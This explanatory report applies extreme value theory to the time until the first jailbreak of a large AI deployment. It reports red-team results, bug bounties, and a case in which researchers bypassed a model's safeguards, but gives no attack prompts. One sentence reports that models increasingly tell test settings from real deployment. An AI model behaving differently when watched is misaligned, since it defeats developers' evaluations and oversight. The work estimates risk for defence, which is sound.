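# Does the time to the first jailbreak in a large AI deployment follow an extreme-value law?

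## What counts as the first jailbreak in a large deployment?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes an AI model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies that build large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon. Many also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block those that look dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has still found a jailbreak that works across a range of malicious requests in every system it has tested for one, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

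By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and any of them might be the first to jailbreak a newly released model. The time to the first jailbreak is the shortest of their individual waits. Extreme value theory describes the smallest or largest of many random quantities, and hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century. When the quantities are independent and follow the same distribution, their minimum or maximum can have only a few kinds of limiting law.

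Testing whether the time to the first jailbreak follows an extreme-value law requires deciding what counts as a jailbreak. Changing the definition can shift the date of the first jailbreak by weeks or mean that none occurred.

### One answer, one method, or a universal jailbreak

People use the word "jailbreak" for at least three things. The smallest is a single disallowed answer, which perhaps nobody could reproduce. A narrow jailbreak is a repeatable method for getting one kind of forbidden help. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across many different forbidden requests.

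These events can differ greatly in frequency. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The trade outlet SC Media reported the company's test results. Automated attacks on mostly simple hacking tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time, so a tester who counts single answers would expect a first success within twenty or so attacks. Outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty and found two jailbreaks that worked for a specific task and no universal one. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the automated attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. Still, the first jailbreak of the same model comes almost at once, after tens of thousands of attempts, or not at all, depending on which event is counted.

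A success rate per attempt also doesn't show whether the successes have anything in common. Anthropic reported that its first generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The remaining 4.4% could come from one trick that always works on a small set of topics, which an attacker could pass on to others, or from isolated attempts that succeeded by chance and left no method to share.

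Researchers also disagree on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as "universal". *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested candidates against ten queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), used eight queries from various harmful categories, required detailed answers to all of them, and accepted an answer if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five misuse domains. A method that works only on cyberattack requests, but on nearly all of them, would meet this last standard and could still fail the eight-query test.

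Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It calls a jailbreak minor if the jailbreak gets only into that margin. As of June 30, 2026, three weeks after release, Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor and knew of no universal one. A post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), gives a very different impression, but both accounts can be right because they count different events.

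A jailbreak's severity can change after the fact. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak relative to the other tools available on the day of assessment. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before any other tool could would rate as severe. The same behaviour today would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Anyone who records the time to the first *serious* jailbreak therefore has to fix both the severity threshold and the assessment date.

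### What varies when every copy is the same

Engineers often apply extreme value theory to manufactured parts. A chain breaks at its weakest link, and the links differ because no factory makes them perfectly alike. A fleet is all running copies of one deployed model, together with the users and programs that query them. Every copy runs the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, and normally has the same safeguards, so the fleet has no weak link like a chain's. The definition of a fleet should include the safeguards because they can differ between deployments with the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, one for the public and one with looser safeguards for vetted users. A request that counts as a jailbreak of the first may be permitted use of the second.

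Most of the variation comes from the users, the prompts they write and chance. Chance matters because a language model samples its answers at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that many queries have an elicitation probability below 1% but above zero. A prompt that the model refuses almost every time can therefore produce useful instructions if someone sends it often enough.

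It therefore makes more sense to attach the risk to a source, which is a single unit that can produce a failure, such as a user, an account or a conversation. A source's onset time is the time until it produces its first jailbreak. The first-incident time is the smallest onset time among all sources in the deployment. An onset time may be infinite, for example for a user who only asks for help with spelling, and the mathematics still holds.

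### Three clocks

The obvious units for measuring the time to the first jailbreak are queries served, calendar time and hours of attacker effort. The choice of unit can greatly affect whether a jailbreak counts as early.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government restricted access to it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which outside and internal teams had attacked for thousands of hours before launch. If only a hundred million people had sent one query a day, the fleet would have served some 300 million queries by June 12. The jailbreak therefore came very early in calendar time but late when measured by queries or attack effort.

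Two models can also differ greatly in the effort needed to jailbreak them but little in the calendar time. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for one model, and more than 7 hours to develop one for a model released six months later. This roughly fortyfold difference in effort might not show up in a count of days since launch, because an expert who started work on the morning of each launch would have broken both models by the evening.

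Calendar time is easy to measure, but testers' effort and query counts are harder. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimated its testers' effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. *Constitutional Classifiers++* relied on testers' own reports of their hours. Its query count included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. The same problem is much larger in a public deployment, where most queries come from people who are not attacking anything. A clock should measure exposure, which is the amount of use at risk, and counting harmless queries as exposure makes a model look safer than it is.

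The wait until the first jailbreak can also be measured in money spent. Timm and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that an attacker using their toolkit at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower limit on the cost for those models.

### The formula for the minimum

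Write T for the onset time of one source and F(t) for the probability that T is at most t. The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that the source has produced no jailbreak by time t. The hazard is the rate of failure at a given moment among sources that have not yet failed:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

where f(t) is the slope of F at t. Over a short interval of length d, a source that has not yet failed has a probability of about h(t) × d of failing.

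The simplest case is a constant hazard λ. The survival function is then S(t) = exp(−λt), the exponential law, and the average wait is 1/λ. This law is memoryless, so a user who has gone a hundred days without a jailbreak is exactly as likely to produce one tomorrow as a user who signed up this morning. That is a strong assumption, because people learn from their failed attempts.

Now take N sources that are independent of one another and share the same F. The first incident comes later than t only if all N sources are still without a jailbreak at t. Each has probability 1 − F(t) of being so, and independence allows one to multiply:

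P(first > t) = (1 − F(t))^N

When F(t) is small, the logarithm of 1 − F(t) is very nearly −F(t), which gives the more convenient form

P(first > t) ≈ exp(−N F(t))

The expected number of sources that have failed by time t is N F(t). The first incident becomes likely around the time this number reaches one, which is when F(t) reaches 1/N. In a deployment with a million users, the first-incident time therefore depends on the lower tail of F, where F is about one in a million. Whether a typical user would take ten years or a thousand to produce a jailbreak has almost no effect on the first-incident time.

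Suppose that each user has a one-in-a-million chance per day of producing a jailbreak. A single user would wait a million days on average, or about 2,700 years. With a million such users the expected number of failures on the first day is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. If the hazard is constant, the fleet as a whole also follows an exponential law, with N times the hazard of one user:

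| Users | Chance of a jailbreak on day one | Time by which a first jailbreak is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 693 days |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 6.9 days |
| 1 million | 63% | 17 hours |
| 700 million | practically 100% | 86 seconds |

The same reasoning works with queries as the sources. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of every (1 − pᵢ). Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. Multiplying the probabilities assumes independence in both versions, and users who copy one another's prompts are not independent.

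### Who would notice?

The formula gives the time when the first jailbreak occurs. A company or a newspaper records when somebody detects or publishes a jailbreak, which can be much later.

Suppose that in the fleet of a million users, the developer's monitoring catches each jailbreak with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it has caught nothing by time t is then about exp(−q N F(t)). If jailbreaks occur about once a day and q is 1%, the developer waits a hundred days on average to detect one, and by then about a hundred have happened. The first detected jailbreak may not be the first that occurred, because the monitoring may catch a clumsy one from week three before a careful one from week one. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. If it deletes an unflagged conversation after that period, any jailbreak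 in it will probably stay unknown.

The published record of Fable 5 has gaps of this kind. Anthropic's timeline gives June 9 for the release and June 12 for the government's directive, but no date for the Amazon researchers' first success. Announcements can also add events that may not belong in the data. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after launch and that Anthropic replied it was not a real one. This case would be the first jailbreak in a dataset built from announcements, but would be missing from one built from the developer's confirmations.

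Developers would prefer to learn about the first jailbreak before it happens, but their tests are small. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test with 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a million queries. If all 1,000 queries pass, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At a billion queries a day drawn from the same mix, that still allows up to about three million failures daily. The true number is likely to be far lower, because most people are not attacking the model, but developers can't establish that from the test alone. Some methods try to extrapolate from small tests to large deployments, but they require the test to resemble real use. This is now harder to guarantee because, as Bengio and colleagues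 report, models more commonly distinguish test settings from real-world deployment.

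## Which laws can the earliest of many independent failures follow?

Using the formula (1 − F(t))^N for the first-incident time requires knowing F, and nobody knows F for jailbreaks. Extreme value theory partly avoids this problem because, when N is large, the first-incident time can follow only two laws if it follows a limiting law at all.

### The theorem for minima

As N grows, the first-incident time M shrinks towards the shortest onset time possible under F, and its distribution on a fixed time axis narrows to a spike. To see the distribution's shape, we have to rescale M by subtracting a constant b_N and dividing the result by a positive constant a_N, where both constants depend on N. The central limit theorem uses the same kind of rescaling to get a bell curve from sums of random quantities.

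The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem makes three assumptions. The onset times are independent, they all have the same distribution F, and there are constants a_N and b_N for which P((M − b_N)/a_N > x) approaches a limit G(x) that is not itself a spike. Up to a shift and a stretch, G must then be one of these:

| Limit law | G(x) | Lower tail of F that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape k | exp(−x^k) for x ≥ 0 | F falls to zero at a shortest possible time, as the power k of the time beyond it |
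| Gumbel | exp(−e^x) for all x | F falls faster than any power |
| Fréchet, index α | exp(−(−x)^(−α)) for x < 0, and 0 above | F stretches down to minus infinity, as a power |

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found these laws in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko worked out in 1943 which distributions lead to which limit.

Failure times measured from launch cannot be negative, which rules out the Fréchet law, because a minimum can have a Fréchet limit only if F has no lower bound. Lawley (2019), in *Distribution of extreme first passage times of diffusion*, excludes the Fréchet law for search times for the same reason. Engineers have long used the other two laws, Gumbel and Weibull, and GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* lists only these as of interest for minima.

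A doubling test helps to distinguish a Weibull limit from a Gumbel limit when the shortest possible failure time is zero. It tracks the ratio F(2t)/F(t) as t approaches zero, where F(t) is the chance of failing by time t. Under a Weibull limit with shape k, the ratio settles at 2^k. If it grows without bound, the Weibull law is impossible and any limit must be Gumbel. The ratio can also settle at 1, in which case very early failures are so common that no choice of constants produces a limit. The theorem allows this case because it restricts the form of a limit but does not guarantee that one exists.

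None of this depends on typical users. Lawley (2020), in *Extreme first passage times for random walks on networks*, illustrates the point with walkers who move at random between the nodes of a network until they reach a target. One network is large and tangled and the other is little more than a single path, but the shortest route to the target is the same in both. A typical walker wanders the tangled network for a long time, but the fastest of a great many goes almost straight to the target, so its arrival time has the same limiting law in both networks.

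### Weibull: early failures as a power of time

Suppose that for small t the chance of a jailbreak by time t is close to c × t^k, where c and k are positive constants. The approximation P(M > t) ≈ exp(−N F(t)) becomes

P(M > t) ≈ exp(−N c t^k)

If we measure time in units of a_N = 1/(cN)^(1/k), so that t = a_N x, both N and c cancel, leaving exp(−x^k), the Weibull law with shape k. There is no shift, so b_N = 0. The median first-incident time is (ln 2 / (cN))^(1/k). Multiplying the number of sources by 1,000 therefore divides this median by 1,000 if k is 1, by about 32 if k is 2 and by 10 if k is 3.

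A Weibull distribution with shape 1 is an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard. If a user makes r attempts an hour and each has the same small chance p of success, the probability F(t) of a success within t hours is close to r p t for small t.

Higher shapes arise when a jailbreak takes several steps. If a user must complete k steps in order, and each has a constant rate λ of being finished, then for short t the chance of finishing all of them is about

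F(t) ≈ (λt)^k / k!

Lawley proves a more general version in which the steps may have different rates. The product of the rates replaces λ^k, and k is the number of steps on the shortest route to the target.

Three layers of defence, say an input classifier, a model trained to refuse and an output classifier, give a shape of 3 only if an attacker can solve the layers one at a time and keep each solution. If every attempt has to get past all three afresh, the chance of success per attempt is the product of three small probabilities, and the shape is still 1. The layers then lower c but don't change k. With a 1% chance of beating each layer, an attacker who starts afresh every time has a 0.01% chance of success within 100 attempts, while one who works on one layer per attempt and keeps partial progress has a chance of about 8%.

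For large enough N, the route with the smallest k determines the first-incident time, however unlikely that route is. Suppose that a jailbreak normally takes three equally hard steps and that the median user needs 10 hours. The median first-incident time is then about 38 minutes among 1,000 users, 3.6 minutes among a million and 22 seconds among a billion. Now suppose there is also a shortcut, a single lucky prompt that works about once in 100,000 hours of use. It makes no visible difference among 1,000 users, but it lowers the median to 2.6 minutes among a million and to a quarter of a second among a billion. A developer who tested the model with 1,000 people would have found that shape 3 fit well and extrapolated it wrongly to larger deployments.

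There is some evidence that language models follow this kind of arithmetic, but it concerns the quality of answers rather than waiting times. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies drawing many answers to one question and having a judge pick the best. In its simplified mathematical model, with a perfect judge, the squared error of the chosen answer falls as one over the square of the number drawn. This is the Weibull case with shape 1, applied to the distance between an answer and the target. If the density of answers near the target is instead proportional to that distance raised to a power β, the shape becomes 1 + β and the squared error falls as the number drawn to the power −2/(1 + β), so the exponent depends only on the density close to the target. Halder and Pehlevan found that this more general formula fits the error they measured when real language models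 answered school mathematics problems and a nearly ideal judge chose among the answers.

In a real deployment, every jailbreak also takes some minimum time, because the model has to write the forbidden answer before anyone can receive it. If every route takes at least t_min, the Weibull law applies to M − t_min, and b_N equals t_min. This minimum is negligible when the first incident takes days, but t_min makes up most of the time to the first incident when the formula without it gives a fraction of a second.

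### Gumbel: early failures rarer than any power

In the other case, the lower tail of F gets steeper without limit as t approaches zero. Choose b_N as the time at which F(b_N) = 1/N, when the expected number of failures reaches one. M will probably fall in a narrow window around b_N. Across this window the logarithm of F is nearly a straight line, so

F(b_N + a_N x) ≈ e^x / N, with a_N = F(b_N) / f(b_N)

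where f is the slope of F. Multiplying by N and putting the result into exp(−N F(t)) gives exp(−e^x), the Gumbel law.

Log-normal onset times behave in this way. A time is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which is a reasonable guess when the effects of skill, patience and luck multiply. For a power law c t^k, a plot of log F against log t is a straight line with slope k. For a log-normal time whose logarithm has standard deviation σ, the slope at the point where F is 1/N is roughly √(2 ln N)/σ. This slope grows with N, so no fixed power can describe the tail, and the scale a_N is b_N divided by the slope.

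A second route to the Gumbel law treats progress towards a jailbreak as a random walk. Suppose that every user starts at the same distance L from success and drifts back and forth at random, with a diffusivity D that measures how fast they wander. (Thresholds that differ between users can change the law.) Lawley gives the resulting lower tail for movement along a line:

F(t) ≈ √(4Dt/(πL²)) × exp(−C/t), with C = L²/(4D)

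The exponential factor almost entirely determines the first-incident time. The probability that a walker reaches the threshold in half the time is roughly the square of the original probability. Setting N exp(−C/t) equal to one gives t = C / ln N, which is the leading term of b_N. The scale a_N is C/(ln N)². The first-incident time therefore falls only as 1/ln N, where N is the number of users, so going from a thousand users to a million roughly halves it.

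The doubling test shows that this is far from a power law. If the median walker takes 10 hours, extending the period from one hour to two multiplies the chance of success by about 4, while extending it from 6 minutes to 12 multiplies it by about 120,000.

Some walkers stray so far that the average onset time is infinite, but the first of 1,000 still arrives after about 24 minutes.

Lawley describes a biological case in which many searchers must each travel a distance to reach a target. A single calcium ion takes about 120 milliseconds to travel from the head of a dendritic spine, a small bulb on a nerve cell, to a receptor at its base. About 1,000 ions enter at once, and the fastest arrive within 2 to 3 milliseconds. If each ion had a constant chance of arriving at every instant, the first of 1,000 would arrive in only 0.12 milliseconds on average. The first arrival takes about twenty times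 longer than that because the ions have to cover the distance.

Whether jailbreaking resembles a constant chance or a distance is an empirical matter, and the answer may change with N. Madrid and Lawley (2020), in *Competition between slow and fast regimes for extreme first passage times of diffusion*, studied searchers who look for a very small target and all start some way from it. A typical searcher misses the target many times, so its search time is close to exponential. For moderate N, the fastest search is exponential too, and its mean is the single-searcher mean divided by N. For very large N the time needed to cover the distance takes over and the law becomes Gumbel. They found that the larger of two simple expressions approximates the mean first time well:

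mean of M ≈ the larger of (single-searcher mean)/N and (L²/D)/(4 ln N)

If a single searcher takes 1,000 hours on average and the diffusion time L²/D is one hour, the first success among 1,000 searchers takes about an hour. With a million searchers, the exponential rule would give a mean of 3.6 seconds, but the actual mean is about 65 seconds because searchers need time to cover the distance. The changeover from the exponential rule to this distance limit comes at around 43,000 searchers, so tests with a few hundred people would not have shown it.

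The limiting law also depends on whether progress is smooth or stepwise. Lawley compared a continuous random walk with the same walk cut into small jumps. As the jumps get smaller, the two become almost indistinguishable for one walker, but the time of the fastest of many walkers still has a Gumbel limit for the continuous walk and a Weibull limit for the stepwise walk. The Weibull shape parameter is the smallest number of jumps needed. An attacker sends whole messages, so the stepwise version is the more literal description. If a single message can ever succeed, the shape is 1 and the strict limit for very large N is the exponential law. That limit may apply only when N is far larger than any actual number of users, and the smooth walk may be the better approximation for smaller N.

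### One median, four answers

The table gives the median time to the first incident under four assumptions about F, all with a median onset time of 10 hours for one user. The values come from solving (1 − F(t))^N = 1/2 without using a limit law.

| Onset time of one user | First of 1,000 users | First of 1,000,000 users | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 36 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 1,000 times |
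| Weibull, shape 3 | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 10 times |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 24.5 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 5.1 times |
| Random walk to a fixed threshold | 23.7 minutes | 11.1 minutes | 2.1 times |

The first incident among a million users comes after anywhere from 0.04 seconds to 11 minutes, although the median user's time is the same in every row. In practice, the exponential entry for a million users means as soon as the model can finish an answer. The order of the rows also changes with the number of users. Among 1,000 users, the Weibull case is the slowest, and the log-normal and random-walk cases are less than a minute apart. Among a million, the random walk takes more than twice as long as the log-normal and nearly twice as long as the Weibull.

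Knowing the distribution's family is also not enough to predict the time of the first incident. Doubling σ to 2 in the log-normal row brings the first incident among 1,000 users forward from 24.5 minutes to one minute, and among a million from 4.8 minutes to 2.3 seconds. The three-step process described earlier has the same shape and median as the Weibull row, but its first incident comes at 38 minutes rather than 60 among 1,000 users, and at 3.6 minutes rather than 6 among a million. The shape k controls how fast the wait falls as N grows, and for a given k, the constant c sets how long the wait is at each N.

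Ordinary samples of failure times give little help in choosing a row. In *Stochasticity of fatigue failure times in sheared glasses*, Maity, Khandare and colleagues (2026) simulated model glasses under repeated strain and recorded how many cycles each sample survived. They fitted six distributions, including the Weibull, the log-normal and the inverse Gaussian, which describes the time a random walk with steady drift takes to reach a threshold. With 400 samples from one simulation and 1,000 from another, all six fitted comparably well, and the log-normal and inverse Gaussian were practically indistinguishable. Yet Weibull onset times lead to a Weibull minimum, while log-normal and inverse Gaussian times lead to a Gumbel minimum. A sample of a few hundred contains almost no information about events with a probability of one in a million, and anyone who fits recorded jailbreak times faces the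 same limitation.

### Gumbel on one scale, Weibull on another

The contrast between the two laws is partly a matter of units. If T follows a Weibull law with scale a and shape b, then log T follows the Gumbel law for minima with location log a and scale 1/b, as MathWorks' *Extreme Value Distribution* notes. The derivation takes one line. Since P(T > t) = exp(−(t/a)^b), writing t = e^y gives

P(log T > y) = exp(−e^(b(y − log a)))

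which is the Gumbel form. Two analysts could thus plot the same first-incident times, one in hours and the other in powers of ten, and report different extreme-value laws. Both would be right.

Minitab's *Uses of the smallest extreme value distribution to model reliability data* cautions that the two laws are still not interchangeable in practice. It cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends trying the Gumbel form for minima of quantities that can be positive or negative. Logarithms of times can be either, but times in hours are never negative, so a Gumbel law fitted to raw hours always gives some probability to a jailbreak before launch.

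The change of scale also explains why the minimum of log-normal times is approximately Weibull at any realistic N, although its limit is Gumbel. The logarithm of a log-normal time follows a normal distribution, and the smallest of many such logarithms is approximately Gumbel. By the equivalence just derived, M itself is approximately Weibull, but with a shape that grows with N. With σ = 1, the shape that best matches F near 1/N is about 3.4 for 1,000 users, 4.9 for a million and 6.2 for a billion. A Weibull law resembles a Gumbel law more closely as its shape increases, which is why the limit is Gumbel, but the shape grows too slowly for any real deployment to get close to that limit.

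Using the Gumbel law with too few users can cause large errors at the earliest times, which matter most. For a million users with log-normal onset times (σ = 1, median 10 hours), there is a 1% chance that the first jailbreak comes within 2.2 minutes. A Weibull law with shape 4.9, matched to F at the point where F is one in a million, puts the 1% mark at 2.0 minutes. A Gumbel law matched at the same point puts it at 22 seconds and gives a 0.7% chance that the first jailbreak happens before the model is released.

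### How slowly the limit arrives

Mathematicians have measured the speed of convergence for the bell curve in detail. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, recount a result by Peter Hall from 1979: whatever rescaling constants one chooses, the largest gap between the true distribution and the Gumbel law shrinks no faster than 1/log n, where n is the sample size. For the usual textbook constants they derive the leading term of the gap exactly:

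(log log n)² / (16 e log n)

This equals 1.24 percentage points for a sample of a thousand, 1.15 for a million and 1.02 for a billion, so increasing the sample a millionfold reduces it by less than a fifth. By symmetry the result holds for minima as well as maxima, so it applies to the logarithm of a log-normal first-incident time. Convergence is even slower for the time in hours, because the change of scale adds an error that shrinks only as 1/√(log n).

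The approximation P(M > t) ≈ exp(−N F(t)) becomes accurate at much smaller N than any limit law does. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) breaks the approximation of a bell curve's extremes by the Gumbel law into steps and bounds the error of each. The first step replaces the exact probability with an exponential of the expected number of extreme values, and its error is of order log(n)/n, or around one in 100,000 for a million users. Nearly all the error comes from the later steps, which convert the expected number to the standard Gumbel form. It is therefore better to put a credible estimate of the lower tail straight into exp(−N F(t)). The limit laws are more useful for showing how the answer changes with N and for checking whether a proposed formula is possible.

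### Counting in whole attempts

Many researchers record the number of attempts until a jailbreak rather than the number of hours. If each user's attempts are counted separately, the smallest count quickly becomes uninformative as the number of users grows. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 6.7%, so that the median user needs 10 attempts. Among 1,000 users, the chance that nobody succeeds on the first attempt is 0.933^1000, or less than one in 10^29, so the smallest count is almost certainly 1. Similarly, if a jailbreak takes at least three messages, the smallest message count among enough users is almost certainly 3.

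The number of attempts must be a whole number, so F jumps from zero to 6.7% at the first attempt. Because of this jump, no rescaling produces the non-trivial limit that the theorem assumes. The exponential law remains a good approximation only while N × p is far below one. With a success probability of one in 100 million and a million users, for example, N × p is 0.01. The first success then comes after about 100 rounds of attempts on average, so the steps between whole numbers hardly matter.

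Counting all users' attempts in a single sequence avoids the collapse. The first success then takes an average of 1/p attempts, including the successful one, however many users there are. For p = 6.7% that is about 15 attempts across all users, and the calendar time they take depends only on how fast the users collectively make them.

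## How do differences between users and prompts change the answer?

The figure of 1/p attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real queries vary enormously. A request for a pasta recipe has almost no chance of producing a jailbreak, while a carefully worded question about a pathogen might succeed one time in ten. How much this variation matters depends on whether the fleet constantly receives new queries or the same users and prompts recur.

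### New queries every time

Suppose that each query is an independent draw from the same traffic. Each has its own elicitation probability, and the average of these over all the queries the fleet receives is the mean failure probability, p̄. Before anyone looks at which query came up, the chance that it fails is exactly p̄. The draws are independent, so

P(no failure in n queries) = (1 − p̄)^n

This is the geometric law, the whole-number counterpart of the exponential law, and the first failure takes 1/p̄ queries on average. The law is exact for any n, however much the probability of failure varies between prompts. For example, if every query in one fleet has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and in another fleet one query in 10,000 has a 1% chance and the rest never fail, the number of queries to the first failure follows the same law in both.

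Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive this law for a stream of attacks on randomly chosen harmful requests. In one experiment, they randomly changed the text of requests sent to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their fit implies a mean success rate of about 15%, so the first success would take about 7 attempts on average. If one query in a million were such an attack and the rest were harmless, the first success would take about 7 million queries on average.

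The result changes if an attacker picks one request at random and keeps repeating it. The attempts are then no longer independent draws from the traffic, because a request that has failed a hundred times probably has a low success rate. In the same experiment, 7.4% of the requests had still not succeeded after 1,000 attempts each. With a new random request every time, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be about one in 10^69. In the fitted model, the average number of attempts needed for a randomly chosen request to succeed is infinite, because too many requests have success rates close to zero.

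Repeating one randomly chosen prompt is never more likely to produce a jailbreak than sending the same number of separately drawn prompts. In the fleet where one query in 10,000 is risky, a million separately drawn queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one jailbreak, while a million copies of one random query have a one in 10,000 chance.

### Users who keep their own rates

A user who knows how to phrase a request, or who wants forbidden help, carries that over from one day to the next. So suppose that each user i produces jailbreaks at a constant rate Λᵢ. Given these rates, the first-incident time M is exactly exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of the Λᵢ.

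A developer doesn't know this sum before launch. But if the rates are independent draws from a distribution with a finite mean λ̄, the sum over N users will be close to Nλ̄ when N is large, and

P(M > t) ≈ exp(−N λ̄ t)

We would get the same answer if every user had the average rate. For a single randomly chosen user, the exponential law is wrong because the riskiest users tend to fail first, so those who remain are safer on average. The fleet's first failure normally comes too early for this change to matter.

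Suppose one user in 1,000 produces a jailbreak every 1,000 days on average and the rest never do, so the mean rate is one per million user-days. After 1,000 days, 63% of the risky users have produced a jailbreak, and the hazard among all users who have not yet produced one has fallen by about 63%. But with a million users in this mix, the median time to the first jailbreak is 17 hours, the same as if every user had the mean rate.

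The argument breaks down if the mean rate is infinite. Suppose that the share of users with a rate above x falls as a power law for large x:

P(Λ > x) ≈ C x^(−a), with a between 0 and 1

By time t, most users with rates above 1/t have produced a jailbreak, and these make up a share of about C t^a. Averaging exp(−Λt) over all users gives the exact constant:

F(t) ≈ C Γ(1 − a) t^a

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Putting this into exp(−N F(t)) gives a Weibull law with shape a. The step is the same as in Lawley's theorem for networks, except that the power there is at least 1.

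When the shape parameter a is below 1, the time to the first incident is very sensitive to the number of users and hard to predict. With a = 1/2, having a thousand times as many users makes the wait a million times shorter. The 90th percentile of the wait is 478 times the 10th percentile, compared with 22 times under the exponential law. A few extreme users account for most of the total rate, and a forecaster cannot know how extreme they will be.

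Once the users have signed up, their rates are fixed, so the time to the first jailbreak in that deployment is exponential again. The Weibull law with shape a describes how that time varies across many deployments, or the uncertainty of a developer who doesn't yet know who will sign up.

### Could automated users produce such a tail?

A user's jailbreak rate is the number of queries they send per day times the chance of a jailbreak per query. That chance can't exceed 1, so the mean rate across users could be infinite only if the mean number of queries were infinite. Automated users make a long tail in the number of queries plausible, because a program can send millions of messages a day, while a person types perhaps a hundred.

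A long tail in usage does not by itself rule out an exponential limit, though. If usage follows a pure power law in which a fifth of users send four fifths of the queries, the index is about 1.16, so the mean is finite and the limit is still exponential. An index of 1/2 would require far greater inequality. Among a million users, the heaviest would typically send about a trillion times as many queries as the lightest. If the lightest sent one query a day, the heaviest alone would send hundreds of times more than the billions a day that Jones and colleagues give for deployed models.

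Providers also limit how fast an account can send queries, and their hardware limits everyone together. Any such cap makes the mean finite, so for large enough N the exponential law returns. The Weibull law can hold only until the heaviest users reach the cap, which happens at roughly

N ≈ (cap / lightest usage)^a

If the lightest users send 10 queries a day and the cap is 10 million, this threshold is about 1,000 users when a is 1/2 and 63,000 when a is 0.8. A service with hundreds of millions of users would be far past it. Its heaviest users could still contribute most of the total rate, but there would be enough of them to make the total fairly predictable.

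Heavy use affects the time to the first jailbreak only if it carries some risk. A company that sorts ten million customer emails a day adds almost nothing to the chance of a jailbreak, and even less if it sends nearly the same prompt each time. A heavy tail in usage matters more among attackers than among customers, and because there are fewer attackers, their differences are less likely to average out. If one person runs most of the automated attacks on a model, the time to the first jailbreak depends mostly on when that person starts and how good their method is.

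The same incidents could also follow different laws depending on whether a developer plots them against calendar days or queries. If we count queries, a heavy user makes up more of the traffic. Each query's chance of failure is at most 1, so the mean chance can't be infinite, and unequal usage alone can't produce a Weibull law with a shape below 1.

### Users who start at different distances

Lawley's Gumbel limit for random walks applies when every user starts equally far from the boundary of what the model will refuse, but this distance also varies between users. A security researcher who analyses malware all day works close to the boundary and could cross it by accident, while someone planning a holiday is far from it.

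Suppose that some users start arbitrarily close to success, and let g be the density of starting distances at zero, so that a share of about g × y starts within a small distance y. A random walk with diffusivity D covers a distance of roughly √(Dt) in time t, so the users who started within that distance have probably succeeded. The exact result for movement along a line is

F(t) ≈ 2g √(Dt/π)

This is a power law with exponent 1/2, so the first-incident time follows a Weibull law with shape 1/2 and falls as 1/N². Madrid and Lawley find the same 1/N² scaling for searchers who start evenly spread through a region. If users instead advance at a steady speed v, everyone who started within vt has succeeded by time t, and

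F(t) ≈ g v t

which leads to a Weibull law with shape 1, the exponential law.

The table compares the median time to the first incident under different starting positions. In each row, the parameters give a single user a median of 10 hours.

| Starting distance | Movement | First of 1,000 users | First of 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Random walk | 23.7 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
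| Evenly spread from zero | Random walk | 0.06 seconds | Under a microsecond |
| Evenly spread, but nobody in the nearest tenth | Random walk | 2.3 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Evenly spread from zero | Steady | 50 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

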